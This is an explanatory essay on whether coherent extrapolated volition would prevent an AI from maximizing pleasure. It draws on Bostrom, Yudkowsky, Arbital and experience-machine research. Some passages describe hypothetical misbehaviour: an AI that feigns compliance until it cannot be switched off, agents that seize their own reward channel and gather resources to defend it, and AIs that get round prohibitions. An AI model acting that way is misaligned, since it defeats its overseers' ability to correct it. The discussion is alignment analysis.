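# Whether coherent extrapolated volition would stop an AI from maximizing pleasure

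## Pleasure maximization and coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what goal to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that such an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

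Pleasure maximization is the much simpler goal of producing as much pleasant feeling as possible, even if everything else is lost. A designer might arrive at it through hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself, or by wanting people to be happy and specifying that goal carelessly. CEV contains no rule against maximizing pleasure, so any protection it gives people from a future of permanent bliss has to come from what they would turn out to want.

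### Why "make people happy" fails

Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) pointed out that a programmer who wants to use the word must first define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses. Suppose someone manages to do this and gives an AI powerful enough to overrule everyone the final goal of making people happy. In chapter 8 of the book, such an AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

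Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI satisfies the goal as written but violates what its programmers intended. Rewording the goal may not prevent this. An AI with the goal of making people smile could paralyse their faces into a grin. If a rule prohibited interfering with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the motor cortex that controls them. If the goal is pleasure, a more efficient method than the electrodes would be to copy people's minds onto computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one ecstatic minute and replay it forever on fast hardware, provided the copies still counted as "us".

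Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence might understand that its programmers did not mean this. It would still have the goal they wrote, and it would use its understanding of their intentions only where that served the goal, for instance by behaving as they wished until nobody could switch it off. John Danaher, who summarized the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, mentions critics such as Richard Loosemore, who think the argument assumes a style of AI that nobody is obliged to build. That seems fair. Bostrom's case covers machines with a fixed formula for a final goal and leaves open how many future machines will be like that, but it does show that better understanding would not by itself fix a bad goal.

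Better neuroscience would not solve the problem either. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) repeats the exercise with a more careful definition of pleasure, as a "gloss" that small regions of the brain add to a sensation. An AI maximizing pleasure could apply the gloss at full strength to everything people feel. It could also rebuild their brains so that the gloss is added to one experience that takes very few resources to provide, such as lying motionless on the ground. If the definition covers any reward signal, in a brain or in a computer, the AI could instead fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each setting its reward signal to the highest number it can.

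Yudkowsky expected most careless designers to fail earlier than this. If they train an AI on pictures of smiling humans, he wrote, it will cover the solar system with tiny molecular smiley faces, leaving nobody happy or alive. A future in which people survive and feel no distress would require designers to have solved the hard technical problem of making an AI keep the goal they chose, but to have chosen a bad goal. His example is Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent pain but care nothing for the other things people love, such as liberty.

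Like the robot case, keeping living people in bliss is a mistake an AI could make even if the engineering succeeded, because it could have been given the wrong goal. CEV is an answer to the question of what goal to give it. Whether anyone could build a machine that reliably pursues CEV is a separate, hard question.

### Wireheading, the experience machine and hedonium

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward or pleasure systems. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the idea to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into its own brain. In Bostrom's electrode example, an AI wireheads people.

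AI researchers also use "wireheading" for something a machine can do to itself. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by pursuing a numerical reward, and a capable one might seize the reward channel and set it to maximum. Hibbard describes a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in which a "delusion box" lets an agent raise the reward it observes. Ring and Orseau showed that reinforcement-learning agents will choose to use it. An AI could wirehead itself without changing what any human feels, or wirehead every human without touching its own reward. Bostrom argues that a self-wireheading AI would still be dangerous, because it would go on acquiring resources without limit to prolong and defend its signal.

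In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives a person any experiences they like while they float in a tank. It simulates a life, with friends, achievements and, if the person chooses, setbacks. Wireheading supplies only the feeling of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm compare an AI that makes every sensation as pleasurable as possible to one that plugs everybody into experience machines, but the two are only loosely alike. People whose sensations have been made more pleasurable still perceive the real world, and a person in the tank could choose a hard life with little pleasure in it. Surveys about the tank therefore do not directly measure attitudes to wireheading. Someone who rejects the tank because its friendships are fake needs another reason to reject wireheading, which doesn't simulate friendships.

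Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources, with no other features of a life. The EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, credits the term to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. Bostrom suggests that an efficient AI might build minds for pleasure without memory, sensory perception, executive function or language. It might also simulate these minds coarsely, or replace repeated computations with a lookup table. Human brains are an inefficient way to make pleasure, so everyone now alive would likely die, whereas a wireheaded person would still exist.

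According to a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, some of the people who expect an AI with the goal of maximizing happiness to fill the universe with hedonium think this would be good. Practically nobody would argue the same about filling it with molecular smiley faces.

### Fred and the two boxes

CEV starts from the observation that helping someone can mean giving them something other than what they ask for. For example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he decides to take box A. More generally, a person's volition is what they would want if their mistakes were corrected. Extrapolation means working out a person's volition by asking what they would want after specified changes, such as knowing more or thinking more.

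Why is it no help to hand Fred box A? Yudkowsky gives four ways of putting the problem:

- Fred would have been happier on opening box B.
- Fred will look back and wish he had chosen B, whereas if he chooses B he will be satisfied.
- Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and picked A only because he guessed wrong.
- If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

All four versions agree about the boxes but disagree about electrodes. A wireheaded Fred would be happier and would never regret it, because the current would prevent regret. Only the third and fourth versions allow him to refuse, since they appeal to what he wanted beforehand and to what he would choose if he knew the facts. CEV's opening condition, "knew more", is the fourth version. But Yudkowsky also relies on predictable regret at several points, and wireheading easily passes that test if one asks only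 the person who already has the electrode.

The essay also gives a harder example, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer from remote islands and the question is what an AI's code should look like. Fred has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system. Yudkowsky claims that Fred still has relevant wishes, and that he would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. Most people alive today are in roughly the same position with hedonium. They have never considered it, and CEV depends on there being a fact about what they would want if they did.

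### The clauses of the formula

Yudkowsky states CEV as a series of conditions, which he calls poetic and then explains one at a time. "Knew more" covers the case of Fred and the diamond. "Thought faster" covers conclusions a person would reach with more time or more intelligence. For example, someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought they would find and prefer a simple way using three ropes and a teddy bear.

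Yudkowsky illustrates "were more the people we wished we were" with a case in which the problem is a person's motives rather than a missing fact about the world. Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but this is a rationalization, and his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. These beings are a myth from his islands, but his wish to be free of hatred outlasts his belief in them and grows stronger over the years. If his hatred were reduced, as he wants, he would be horrified by the version of himself who planned the murder. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

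This clause could count for or against pleasure, because one person might wish they were less drawn to easy comforts while another might wish they could stop striving and be content.

"Had grown up farther together" means that the extrapolation should model how people change one another, not who each person would become if they made all their decisions alone. Yudkowsky wants it to include the social influences that make people kinder. The hypothetical improved person who results from all these changes is the extrapolated self, and CEV is based on the wishes of these extrapolated selves.

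The next two conditions determine when the AI should act on those wishes. The first, "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", covers cases where the AI cannot predict a single outcome. If it cannot predict which city someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City would end up in, it should keep both options open. Yudkowsky would also have the AI discount wishes that are hard to predict or hard to explain to the person as they are now. Bostrom adds that an AI that cannot predict the details may still be sure of broad outlines, such as that people would not wish to be in constant agony.

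The phrase "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" deals with differences between people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky wrote for a reference site, gives the standard example. Nearly everyone's extrapolated self might object to a machine that turns people into paperclips, but there is no such agreement about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and leave the pizza alone. Wishes cohere when many extrapolated selves strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a clear, strong preference of 10%. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains "coherent" as an instruction to act only on the wishes that agree, though it is easy to misread as a prediction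 that people's wishes will agree.

The final conditions apply people's wishes to the extrapolation process itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people say which of their desires should count. Bostrom's example is an alcoholic who wants a drink but also wants not to want it, and who may prefer that the extrapolation give the craving no weight. Yudkowsky uses "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" to stand for the procedure's ability to rewrite or replace itself, a choice he admits is arbitrary. If extrapolated humanity wanted a democratic world government and no ruling AI, CEV could help set up that government and otherwise stay out of sight.

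### A procedure for asking humanity

CEV is meant as an *initial dynamic*, the first procedure for extrapolating volition that the programmers write, which may then select its own replacement. Its purpose is to find out which solution humanity wants. The answer could be a constitution, a different AI, a set of background rules for the world, or nothing, in which case the system shuts itself down. Yudkowsky partly wrote about CEV as a plan for how an AI should govern, then noticed that he had conflated two purposes and left the correction in the text.

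Asking what people would want is different from predicting what they will come to want. According to the Arbital account, an AI should not simply predict what civilization will think in a thousand years and adopt that, since by then everyone might have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. CEV would follow only changes that come from learning facts, weighing more arguments, or understanding oneself better. Arbital treats the blissed-out civilization as a mistake, but that is correct only if the permitted changes would not lead to the same outcome, which Arbital assumes without showing.

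Arbital presents CEV as the ideal target for people who can already align a superintelligence on a very complicated goal, but as a poor choice for a first advanced AI. It reasons that the mission is open-ended, the definition is recursive, and terms like "know more" depend on values that somebody would have to teach the AI. It recommends limited tasks for a first AI and suggests that the parties might agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky went further and wrote that attempting CEV probably wasn't a good move for humans at their present level of intelligence. Others now cite CEV mainly to distinguish their own approaches from it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), for example, treats it as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

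As a standard for what an ideal AI should do, though, CEV guards against pleasure maximization better than its obvious rival, the goal of doing whatever is morally right, with which Bostrom compares it. Suppose the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, and an AI with that rival goal discovers this. It might then convert the accessible universe into hedonium, regardless of what anybody wanted. Under CEV, even if the theory were true, the AI would act on it only if extrapolated people wanted it to.

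Idealized humanity might endorse maximizing pleasure, in which case coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would not prevent it. *Position* (2026), which argues for putting a fixed floor of honesty and lawfulness under an AI's goals, describes CEV as "volitional all the way down" and gives the example that a CEV agent would tell a benevolent lie if idealized humanity endorsed it. The same reasoning can be applied to wireheading. Yudkowsky recognized the problem but declined to add a list of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten he would get at least three wrong, and that a programmer who fixes the outcome in advance takes the decision away from humanity. He guessed that whatever replaced the initial dynamic would have a bill of rights built in. He also conceded that CEV has the theoretical power to do arbitrarily awful things if the extrapolation fails to find what is good in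 people.

CEV has no clause about pleasure, and Yudkowsky deliberately left out protective clauses. It may still exclude pleasure maximization, but it is unclear how reliably. CEV seems to rule out paperclip maximization easily, since it is hard to think of any fact or argument that would persuade Fred to want it. Pleasure maximization is harder to rule out because bliss has had serious defenders for more than two thousand years, and some of them would say that Fred's objection to it is a mistake that extrapolation should correct.

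## The argument that extrapolation rules out forced bliss

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay does not appear to mention wireheading at all. It comes closest in the remark about careless designers, whose AIs would kill everyone before they could keep anyone happy. The later Arbital account does warn of people accidentally blissing themselves out, but only assumes that CEV would avoid this. The case that CEV protects people from permanent bliss therefore has to come from what Yudkowsky wrote about other dangers. It has four premises:

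1. Refusal: people now reject permanent bliss.
2. Survival: they would still reject it if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wish they were.
3. Agreement: extrapolated selves agree on the rejection widely and strongly enough for it to govern what the AI does.
4. Fixed starting point: the AI cannot change whose wants it consults, for instance by altering people first and consulting them afterwards.

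If all four are true, an AI that carries out CEV will not force bliss on anyone. This conclusion is weaker than a ban, since a person could still ask for an electrode.

The argument assumes that people object to bliss itself, which would be false if they did not mind bliss or were objecting to something else. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) describes a purer test of this than Nozick's experience machine. Scientists offer to connect your brain to a machine that gives you maximal pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life, then launch you into deep space so that nobody can ever interfere. Most people who hear the offer say no, according to the paper's informal report of conversations. But the offer also includes never seeing anyone again, so some of them may have been refusing the isolation rather than the pleasure.

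The argument assumes that people's rejection of forced bliss would survive extrapolation, which is false if the rejection rests on a mistake. Fred would drop his request for box A if he learned where the diamond is, and hedonists think people would drop their refusal of bliss in the same way. The argument also assumes that extrapolated selves would agree. They might split over the question, and *Positive Alignment* is right not to take their convergence for granted.

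Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate why a fixed starting point matters with a simpler goal, satisfying as many human desires as possible. An AI with this goal could build a utopia that suits everyone, but it could score higher by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. CEV also aims to give people what they want, so its defenders need to explain why rewiring people would not satisfy it too.

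Some of the argument's four premises matter more than others. If extrapolated selves split evenly over bliss, the agreement premise is false, but there is no agreement in favour of bliss either, so the AI may leave people alone. If people's current rejection of bliss does not survive extrapolation, the result could be much worse, because they might come to endorse it together.

### The part of a person that says "Yuck"

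The central mechanism appears in Yudkowsky's reply to readers who feared that other people are rotten and that extrapolating their wishes would produce something horrible. He points out that these readers imagine an outcome they fear, then look at it and say "Yuck". Extrapolation runs through the part of a person that judges the outcome, not the part that imagines it. Anyone who calls humanity rotten must be comparing it with something nicer, and that standard also came from a human brain, where the AI can look for it.

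Suppose a reader hears about CEV, pictures a warehouse of people with electrodes in their heads, and recoils. An AI that models this reader well enough to extrapolate their wishes will discover that reaction, and a similar one in most other people, so nobody has to think of wireheading in advance or write a rule about it. The timing also matters, as it did with Fred's electrode, because CEV extrapolates from the wishes of people who are still outside the warehouse.

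Yudkowsky describes a related safeguard as an escape hatch. If people scream, the rules change, and if the AI predicts that they will scream later, the rules change now. This would prevent many bad futures, including the one created by the robots in *With Folded Hands*. Like the test of predictable regret, it is much less useful against forced bliss, because people in that state are unlikely to object. The objection has to come from people who are not yet in it.

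It is also unclear which reactions should count. A few pages before the "Yuck" passage, Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. He thinks even most of the abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He obviously does not want an AI to preserve that reaction forever, and he expects some of the reactions people have today to look just as bad to their descendants. So the recoil from the warehouse protects people only if it would survive more knowledge and thought. In the "Yuck" argument, Yudkowsky explains how the AI would find out whether it would, but gives no reason to expect one answer over the other.

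### What a short list of goals leaves out

One reason to expect the refusal to last is that people want many things, and permanent bliss would take away nearly all of them. Yudkowsky makes the point with a sum. Let *x* be a possible future, and let each term score that future on one human drive:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

The number 245 is only illustrative, but he does claim that there are hundreds of drives. A designer who writes ten great principles for an AI is trying to copy the first ten terms. The copies, V₁ to V₁₀, will not match the originals exactly, and, worse, U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ will be missing altogether. The AI will sacrifice any amount of a value it leaves out for a small gain in one it includes, so it might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty. A designer who tells an AI to maximize pleasure makes the same mistake, but includes only one value.

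Whether humans have hundreds of drives seems to depend mostly on how finely one divides them. Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, gathered 161 motives from the psychological literature and grouped them by how similar people judged them to be. The three broadest groups were meaning, communion and agency. Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021), in *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, used evolutionary theory to propose 15 motives. They confirmed 14 of these, including lust, curiosity, justice and play, in a survey of 500 people in the UK. They also note that psychologists have reached no consensus on the number of motives. This does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only that there are several drives and that pleasure cannot replace the others.

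A list of motives cannot establish that last part, because a hedonist can always reply that curiosity is one more route to pleasure. Choices between goods are better evidence. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of bundles, each combining several aspects of a good life. The respondents gave a lot of weight to happiness and life satisfaction, but also to family, health, security, values and freedoms. *What Do People Want?* (2025) extends the method to 126 aspects and more than a million choices by 3,358 online respondents, and family relationships again stand out. We would not expect people who cared only about happiness to choose this way, unless they doubted that the happiness on offer would last without the family. But the surveys measure trade-offs near ordinary life, so they don't show what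 the same people would give up for a pleasure far beyond anything they have felt.

Yudkowsky addressed that more extreme case in a later essay, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had argued that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery, and Yudkowsky said that he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that research could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be true and still refused, saying he would "make sure never to take them".

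He argues that happiness accompanies most of what people choose but isn't their only reason for choosing it. If he takes an ibuprofen while writing, it reduces his pain, but he may also have taken it so that he could finish the post. To reduce all values to happiness, someone would have to show that nothing else ever matters to a decision, which is a very demanding standard.

Yudkowsky still values experience. He sees no worth in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures nobody sees, and he thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and enjoys it. He would not enter a simulated world of lovable but mindless characters, even if he could take a pill to forget it was simulated. He also cares whether people reach their future by their own efforts, and would count hidden manipulation against an outcome even if the victims never noticed. He therefore has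 an objection to forcing bliss on people that is separate from his objection to the bliss itself.

One commenter argued that if Yudkowsky values discovery and other people don't, it must be because valuing it makes him happy, but admitted that this makes happiness the final goal by definition rather than by evidence. Defined that way, hedonism no longer implies that he should take the pill, so it doesn't undermine his refusal. A more serious worry is that the essay reports the values of one unusually reflective man who enjoys hard problems. It shows that a person can understand the offer, accept that the pill would bring pleasure, and still decline, but not how common that is.

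Arbital's *Complexity of value* argues that an AI would need very detailed goals to do the right thing without consulting humans any further, because no short formula captures what people care about. The article starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes pleasure along with knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and about two dozen more.

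Some items on the list might be there only because they produce others. Suppose someone says that freedom matters because free people are happier. An AI that could only nudge society might well promote freedom for that reason. A much more powerful AI with the same goal would find a better method, such as setting a large number of brains to maximum happiness, and would then have no reason to promote freedom. People rarely notice this because nobody in ordinary life has enough power to produce happiness without its usual causes.

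The article also describes a hypothetical designer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it suggests a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and after more correction a human in a simulated world. The designer then explains that friendships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each correction gives the AI information it could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

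Arbital adds a mathematical reason to doubt that a short formula for human values exists. Hardly any long strings of data can be compressed into much shorter ones, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. This makes a string picked at random unlikely to be compressible, but human values were not picked at random, and physicists have compressed a huge range of observations into a few equations. The article concedes that it has no central demonstration that every proposed simplification must fail, and the examples are more convincing than the mathematical argument.

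All of this is a good reason to prefer CEV to a formula. Nobody has to list the 245 terms, because the AI looks them up in people's minds. Every drive therefore has some influence when the extrapolation begins, though it may have none by the end. Muehlhauser and Helm, who favour extrapolation, count it as an advantage that the process might simplify people's values by removing accidents of evolution and culture. They ask whether someone who could choose their own preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream. A hedonist can ask the same about adventure or good reputation. The variety of human drives strongly supports the refusal premise, but it supports survival only if thinking about those drives does not reduce their number.

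### Spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolation could give an uncertain or bizarre answer. Yudkowsky proposed three quantities for the AI to track when it does, but he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

- Spread is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is. The AI may be able to say only that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself. If you got the banana you would not want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
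- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree. At medium distance you would need a long education and a lot of argument, after which the wish would seem obvious. At long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

Bliss fits the definition of muddle poorly. The banana wish is muddled because you would be dissatisfied with or without the banana, whereas you would be satisfied with or without an electrode, since you refuse it beforehand and approve of it afterwards. People's reasons for rejecting bliss could still be muddled. Someone might reject it on a principle they ignore everywhere else, and Yudkowsky says that muddled opposition counts for less. If most objections to bliss turned out to be confused, a smaller number of clear-headed hedonists could outweigh them.

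### The cheesecake rule

Influence is whatever the AI does on behalf of wishes that cohere. Spread, muddle and distance all weaken a wish's influence, but they weaken "do this" wishes much faster than "don't do that" wishes.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that extrapolates people so far that they become alien to their present selves. It finds an 80% probability that these remote selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason that anyone today could understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

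The same rule applies to bliss as to cheesecake. If the AI finds an 80% probability that people's remote selves would prize permanent bliss above everything, for reasons that no one now alive could follow, it still should not put an electrode in anybody. At most, it should prevent people from destroying something those selves would badly want, such as the human capacity for intense pleasure. If the remote selves were instead horrified by bliss, the AI should take that warning seriously even though nobody could understand it.

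Yudkowsky argues that "stop" should need less agreement because it closes off less of the future. Ruling out one narrow slice of the possible futures requires little consensus because nearly all the others stay open, while steering humanity into one narrow slice requires much more. The rule makes sense as a response to possible error, since people lose one option by heeding a mistaken warning but may lose all the others by following a mistaken command. A universe of wireheaded people is a very narrow slice, and a universe of hedonium is even narrower, so steering humanity into either would require a great deal of consensus.

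A hedonist could not get round the rule by phrasing the demand as a veto, such as "Stop all this suffering!" Vetoing every future with less than the maximum pleasure would rule out nearly all of them, so it would need as much consensus as a command to enter the narrow range that remains. A veto on torture rules out far less and so would need less consensus. An AI that followed the rule would therefore act against the worst suffering long before it maximized anyone's pleasure, which seems like the right order.

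But the cheesecake example is an easier case than bliss. It is persuasive mostly because Yudkowsky stipulates that the love of cheesecake is incomprehensible, whereas the claim that only pleasure is good is easy to understand. If extrapolated people came to accept that claim after a long course of argument, their wish for bliss would be at medium distance, like Fred's renunciation of murder, which Yudkowsky counts as part of Fred's volition. The rule protects well against a conversion to bliss that nobody can explain, but less well against a conversion by good arguments, which hedonists claim to have.

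### The rules Yudkowsky took back

Two pages later, the same paper weakens this protection. When Yudkowsky separated the initial dynamic from his picture of a pleasant world to live in, he decided that the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the latter. He calls these rules auxiliary dynamics, optional features that people might add later.

His reason was that if every large change needs overwhelming agreement, people may never agree enough to correct the programmers' initial mistakes. A rule that demands compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on removing it. He therefore thought that a sufficiently strong win might need the power to rewrite the initial dynamic completely. The initial dynamic could still include the influence rules, but only if they did not obstruct such a rewrite.

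Yudkowsky also liked the idea that CEV would choose a few background rules for the world, simple enough for people to learn, and would not optimize every detail of individual lives. An AI that kept to this could hardly wirehead a population, since that would mean interfering with every person's brain. He treated such features as optional and left them out of the initial dynamic because they are complicated, they are guesses, and they are harder to remove later than to add.

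The formula still tells the AI to act where wishes cohere, and Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the paper that the AI must never force an answer. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down. Humanity's indecision alone would therefore not lead to bliss. But the extra margin that made a vote for bliss much harder to win than a vote against it may be missing. Without it, a strong enough majority of hedonists could replace the initial dynamic with one that maximizes pleasure. They might never reverse the decision, because nobody in permanent bliss would want to.

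Near the end of the paper, Yudkowsky says he would not object to an initial dynamic that extrapolates people until their medium-distance wishes agree, provided these do not conflict with "long-distance vetoes". He also guesses that people would want CEV to satisfice, which means stopping at a good enough solution. He has in mind something like emergency first aid for civilization, after which people would decide their own future. A satisficing AI would have no reason to push pleasure to its limit. Both ideas would help a great deal against pleasure maximization, but neither is a requirement, since the first is a rule he would tolerate and the second is a prediction about what people will want.

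The later Arbital account relies more on strength of feeling. It suggests that a small minority who strongly oppose cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, because most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence. Opponents of bliss could hope for the same treatment, but convinced hedonists would believe that the gain from universal bliss was enormous, so a minority that wanted to block it could not count on the majority caring little about the outcome.

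### The Last Judge

The remaining safeguard in the 2004 paper is a Last Judge. Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers might choose a tolerant, broad-minded person to look at the predicted outcome before CEV runs. The Judge answers yes or no and can't ask for changes.

Restricting the Judge to one bit keeps both the Judge and the programmers from designing the future themselves. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the Judge says no, he would let the programmers try another definition of volition, up to a limit of three tries. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and they would then be searching for a result they liked. Arbital adds that after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all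 hidden.

The Last Judge matters here because the Judge is an ordinary, unextrapolated person. The rest of the scheme prevents forced bliss only if people's refusal of it survives extrapolation. If extrapolated humanity came to favor hedonium, the Judge could still look at the result and refuse it, as people do now.

The Judge might not use that chance. Yudkowsky says that something in humanity's future is guaranteed to horrify us, precisely because things will get better, and he wants a Judge who can tolerate that. In an Arbital example, ancient Greeks build a CEV, peek at the result and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in combat. A conscientious Judge who felt sick at universal bliss would have to ask whether that reaction was the same mistake. Yudkowsky's example of a hard case includes weeping parents alongside sage philosophical justifications for what has happened to their children.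 A future of wireheaded people would also come with justifications, but nobody's distress would warn the Judge that something was wrong.

Yudkowsky was not sure that CEV would include a Last Judge. He thought a better theory of safe AI would settle whether it needed one, and that setting one up safely would be difficult. Arbital warns that merely looking at a simulated future could be dangerous, since it might contain things that hack the viewer's mind.

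Arbital also proposes an alternative in which no living person has to look at the result. The AI extrapolates everyone, then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and lets their extrapolated selves vote yes or no on the result. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people that would ignore the welfare of others if they had unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated selves then vote again, and if they still vote no, the AI shuts down. The procedure is meant to deal with a selfish majority, and it might do that well, but it adds very little protection against forced bliss. The voters are extrapolated selves too, so an argument that had persuaded the rest of humanity would probably have persuaded them as well. The filter also would not remove a benevolent hedonist, who cares about everyone's welfare and sincerely believes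 that electrodes would improve it.

### Why there is no ban on wireheading

Yudkowsky refuses to write a ban on wireheading, or any similar clause, into CEV, even though doing so would seem much simpler. He doubts his own ability to draw up a list of rights, but he also has other reasons.

A reader was uneasy that CEV would put inalienable rights to a vote. Yudkowsky responds by asking how the AI would know what those rights are. He argues that they are not written down anywhere in nature, so the AI can learn of them only from people who believe in them. If most extrapolated people would not believe in a certain right, building it into the AI gives a minority power over everyone else.

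Yudkowsky tests this with the case of al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence and honestly fear that they might ruin the future. You would advise them to extrapolate the volition of the whole world without fixing the answer in advance, rather than write in the principles they feel surest about. Yudkowsky concludes that he should take the same advice. A ban on wireheading seems far more reasonable than anything al-Qaeda would write, but programmers who included it would still be building in what they feel sure about.

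*Position* takes the opposite view, and defends its fixed floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness by arguing that almost any set of goals needs one to succeed. Such a floor would stop an AI from tricking people into bliss. But a ban on bliss itself would need a different argument, because it concerns which ends are worth having, and *Position* claims objectivity only about means.

Anyone writing a rule against wireheading would also have to define it. Muehlhauser and Helm describe how hard it is to give an AI even the rule "do not harm humans", since "harm" and "humans" are both ambiguous. Wireheading is no easier to define. A broad definition might prohibit brain stimulation for severe depression, while a narrow one about electrodes would permit a drug with the same effect. Muehlhauser and Helm also expect a superintelligence to get around any rule that keeps it from its goal.

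An AI carrying out CEV would have no reason to wirehead anyone, or to look for such loopholes, unless extrapolated humanity wanted bliss. The ban would therefore matter only if people's extrapolated selves disagreed with it. It would then either protect living people from an extrapolation that had gone wrong or deny them what they would choose with a better understanding, depending on whether people who refuse bliss today are mistaken.

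## Whether people's refusal of the experience machine is a mistake

The best-known evidence that people would refuse bliss comes from Nozick's experience machine. In his 1974 version, you come out of the machine every two years. Nozick told readers to assume that everybody else could plug in too, so nobody had to stay outside to look after the others. In his 1989 version, the choice is for life, friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines, and you forget that you entered. He expected most people to refuse.

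Nozick gave three reasons for refusing the machine. First, people want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind nor anything else, so Nozick called plugging in a kind of suicide. Third, the machine confines people to a man-made reality and cuts them off from anything deeper. The first two reasons count at least as strongly against wireheading, since a person with an electrode doesn't even seem to themselves to be doing anything. The third applies less well, since wireheading doesn't simulate a reality.

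Philosophers mostly use the machine to attack hedonism. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reduces the attack to two premises: plugging in would not be best for you, and hedonism implies that it would be. The argument that CEV protects people from bliss instead assumes that people don't want the machine and still wouldn't after extrapolation, whether or not it would be good for them. Even a hedonist who proved that the machine was best for everyone would still have to show that people who understood the proof would want to plug in.

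### Asking people to leave the machine

For more than thirty years, hardly anyone checked whether people would refuse the experience machine, or why. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, published a test of whether people would leave the machine if they were already in it. He asked 72 undergraduates to imagine a stranger coming to the door and explaining that their whole life so far has been a program in an experience machine, to which they were connected by mistake. "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was," the stranger says, as quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022). They can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to their real life.

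De Brigard divided the students into three groups of 24 and varied what he told each group about their life outside the machine. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to leave when told nothing about it, 13% (three people) when told they were really in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

De Brigard attributed the refusal to status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to remain as they are. On this view, people who refuse Nozick's machine want to keep the life they know, and they would want to keep it just as much if it turned out to be virtual.

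People tend to quote the prison result. Lorenzo Buscicchi's *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives only the 13% and sets it against the large majority who refuse Nozick's original offer. That makes the bias look bigger than it is, because few people think contact with reality is worth a life in prison. The Monaco result is better evidence, since half the group turned down a real life that sounds more pleasant than most. But the students who knew nothing about the outside world had every reason to stay if they cared only about keeping what they had. Slightly more than half of them left anyway, so reality itself seems to have had some appeal.

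Some of the apparent bias may be loyalty to other people. The blog post credits De Brigard with removing the worry that plugging in means abandoning others, but his version raises the same worry about unplugging, because leaving the machine means losing everyone you have ever known. According to *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), a presentation by the philosopher Dan Weijers, Basil Smith has argued that a wish to keep existing relationships may explain De Brigard's results, and that this wish may be perfectly rational.

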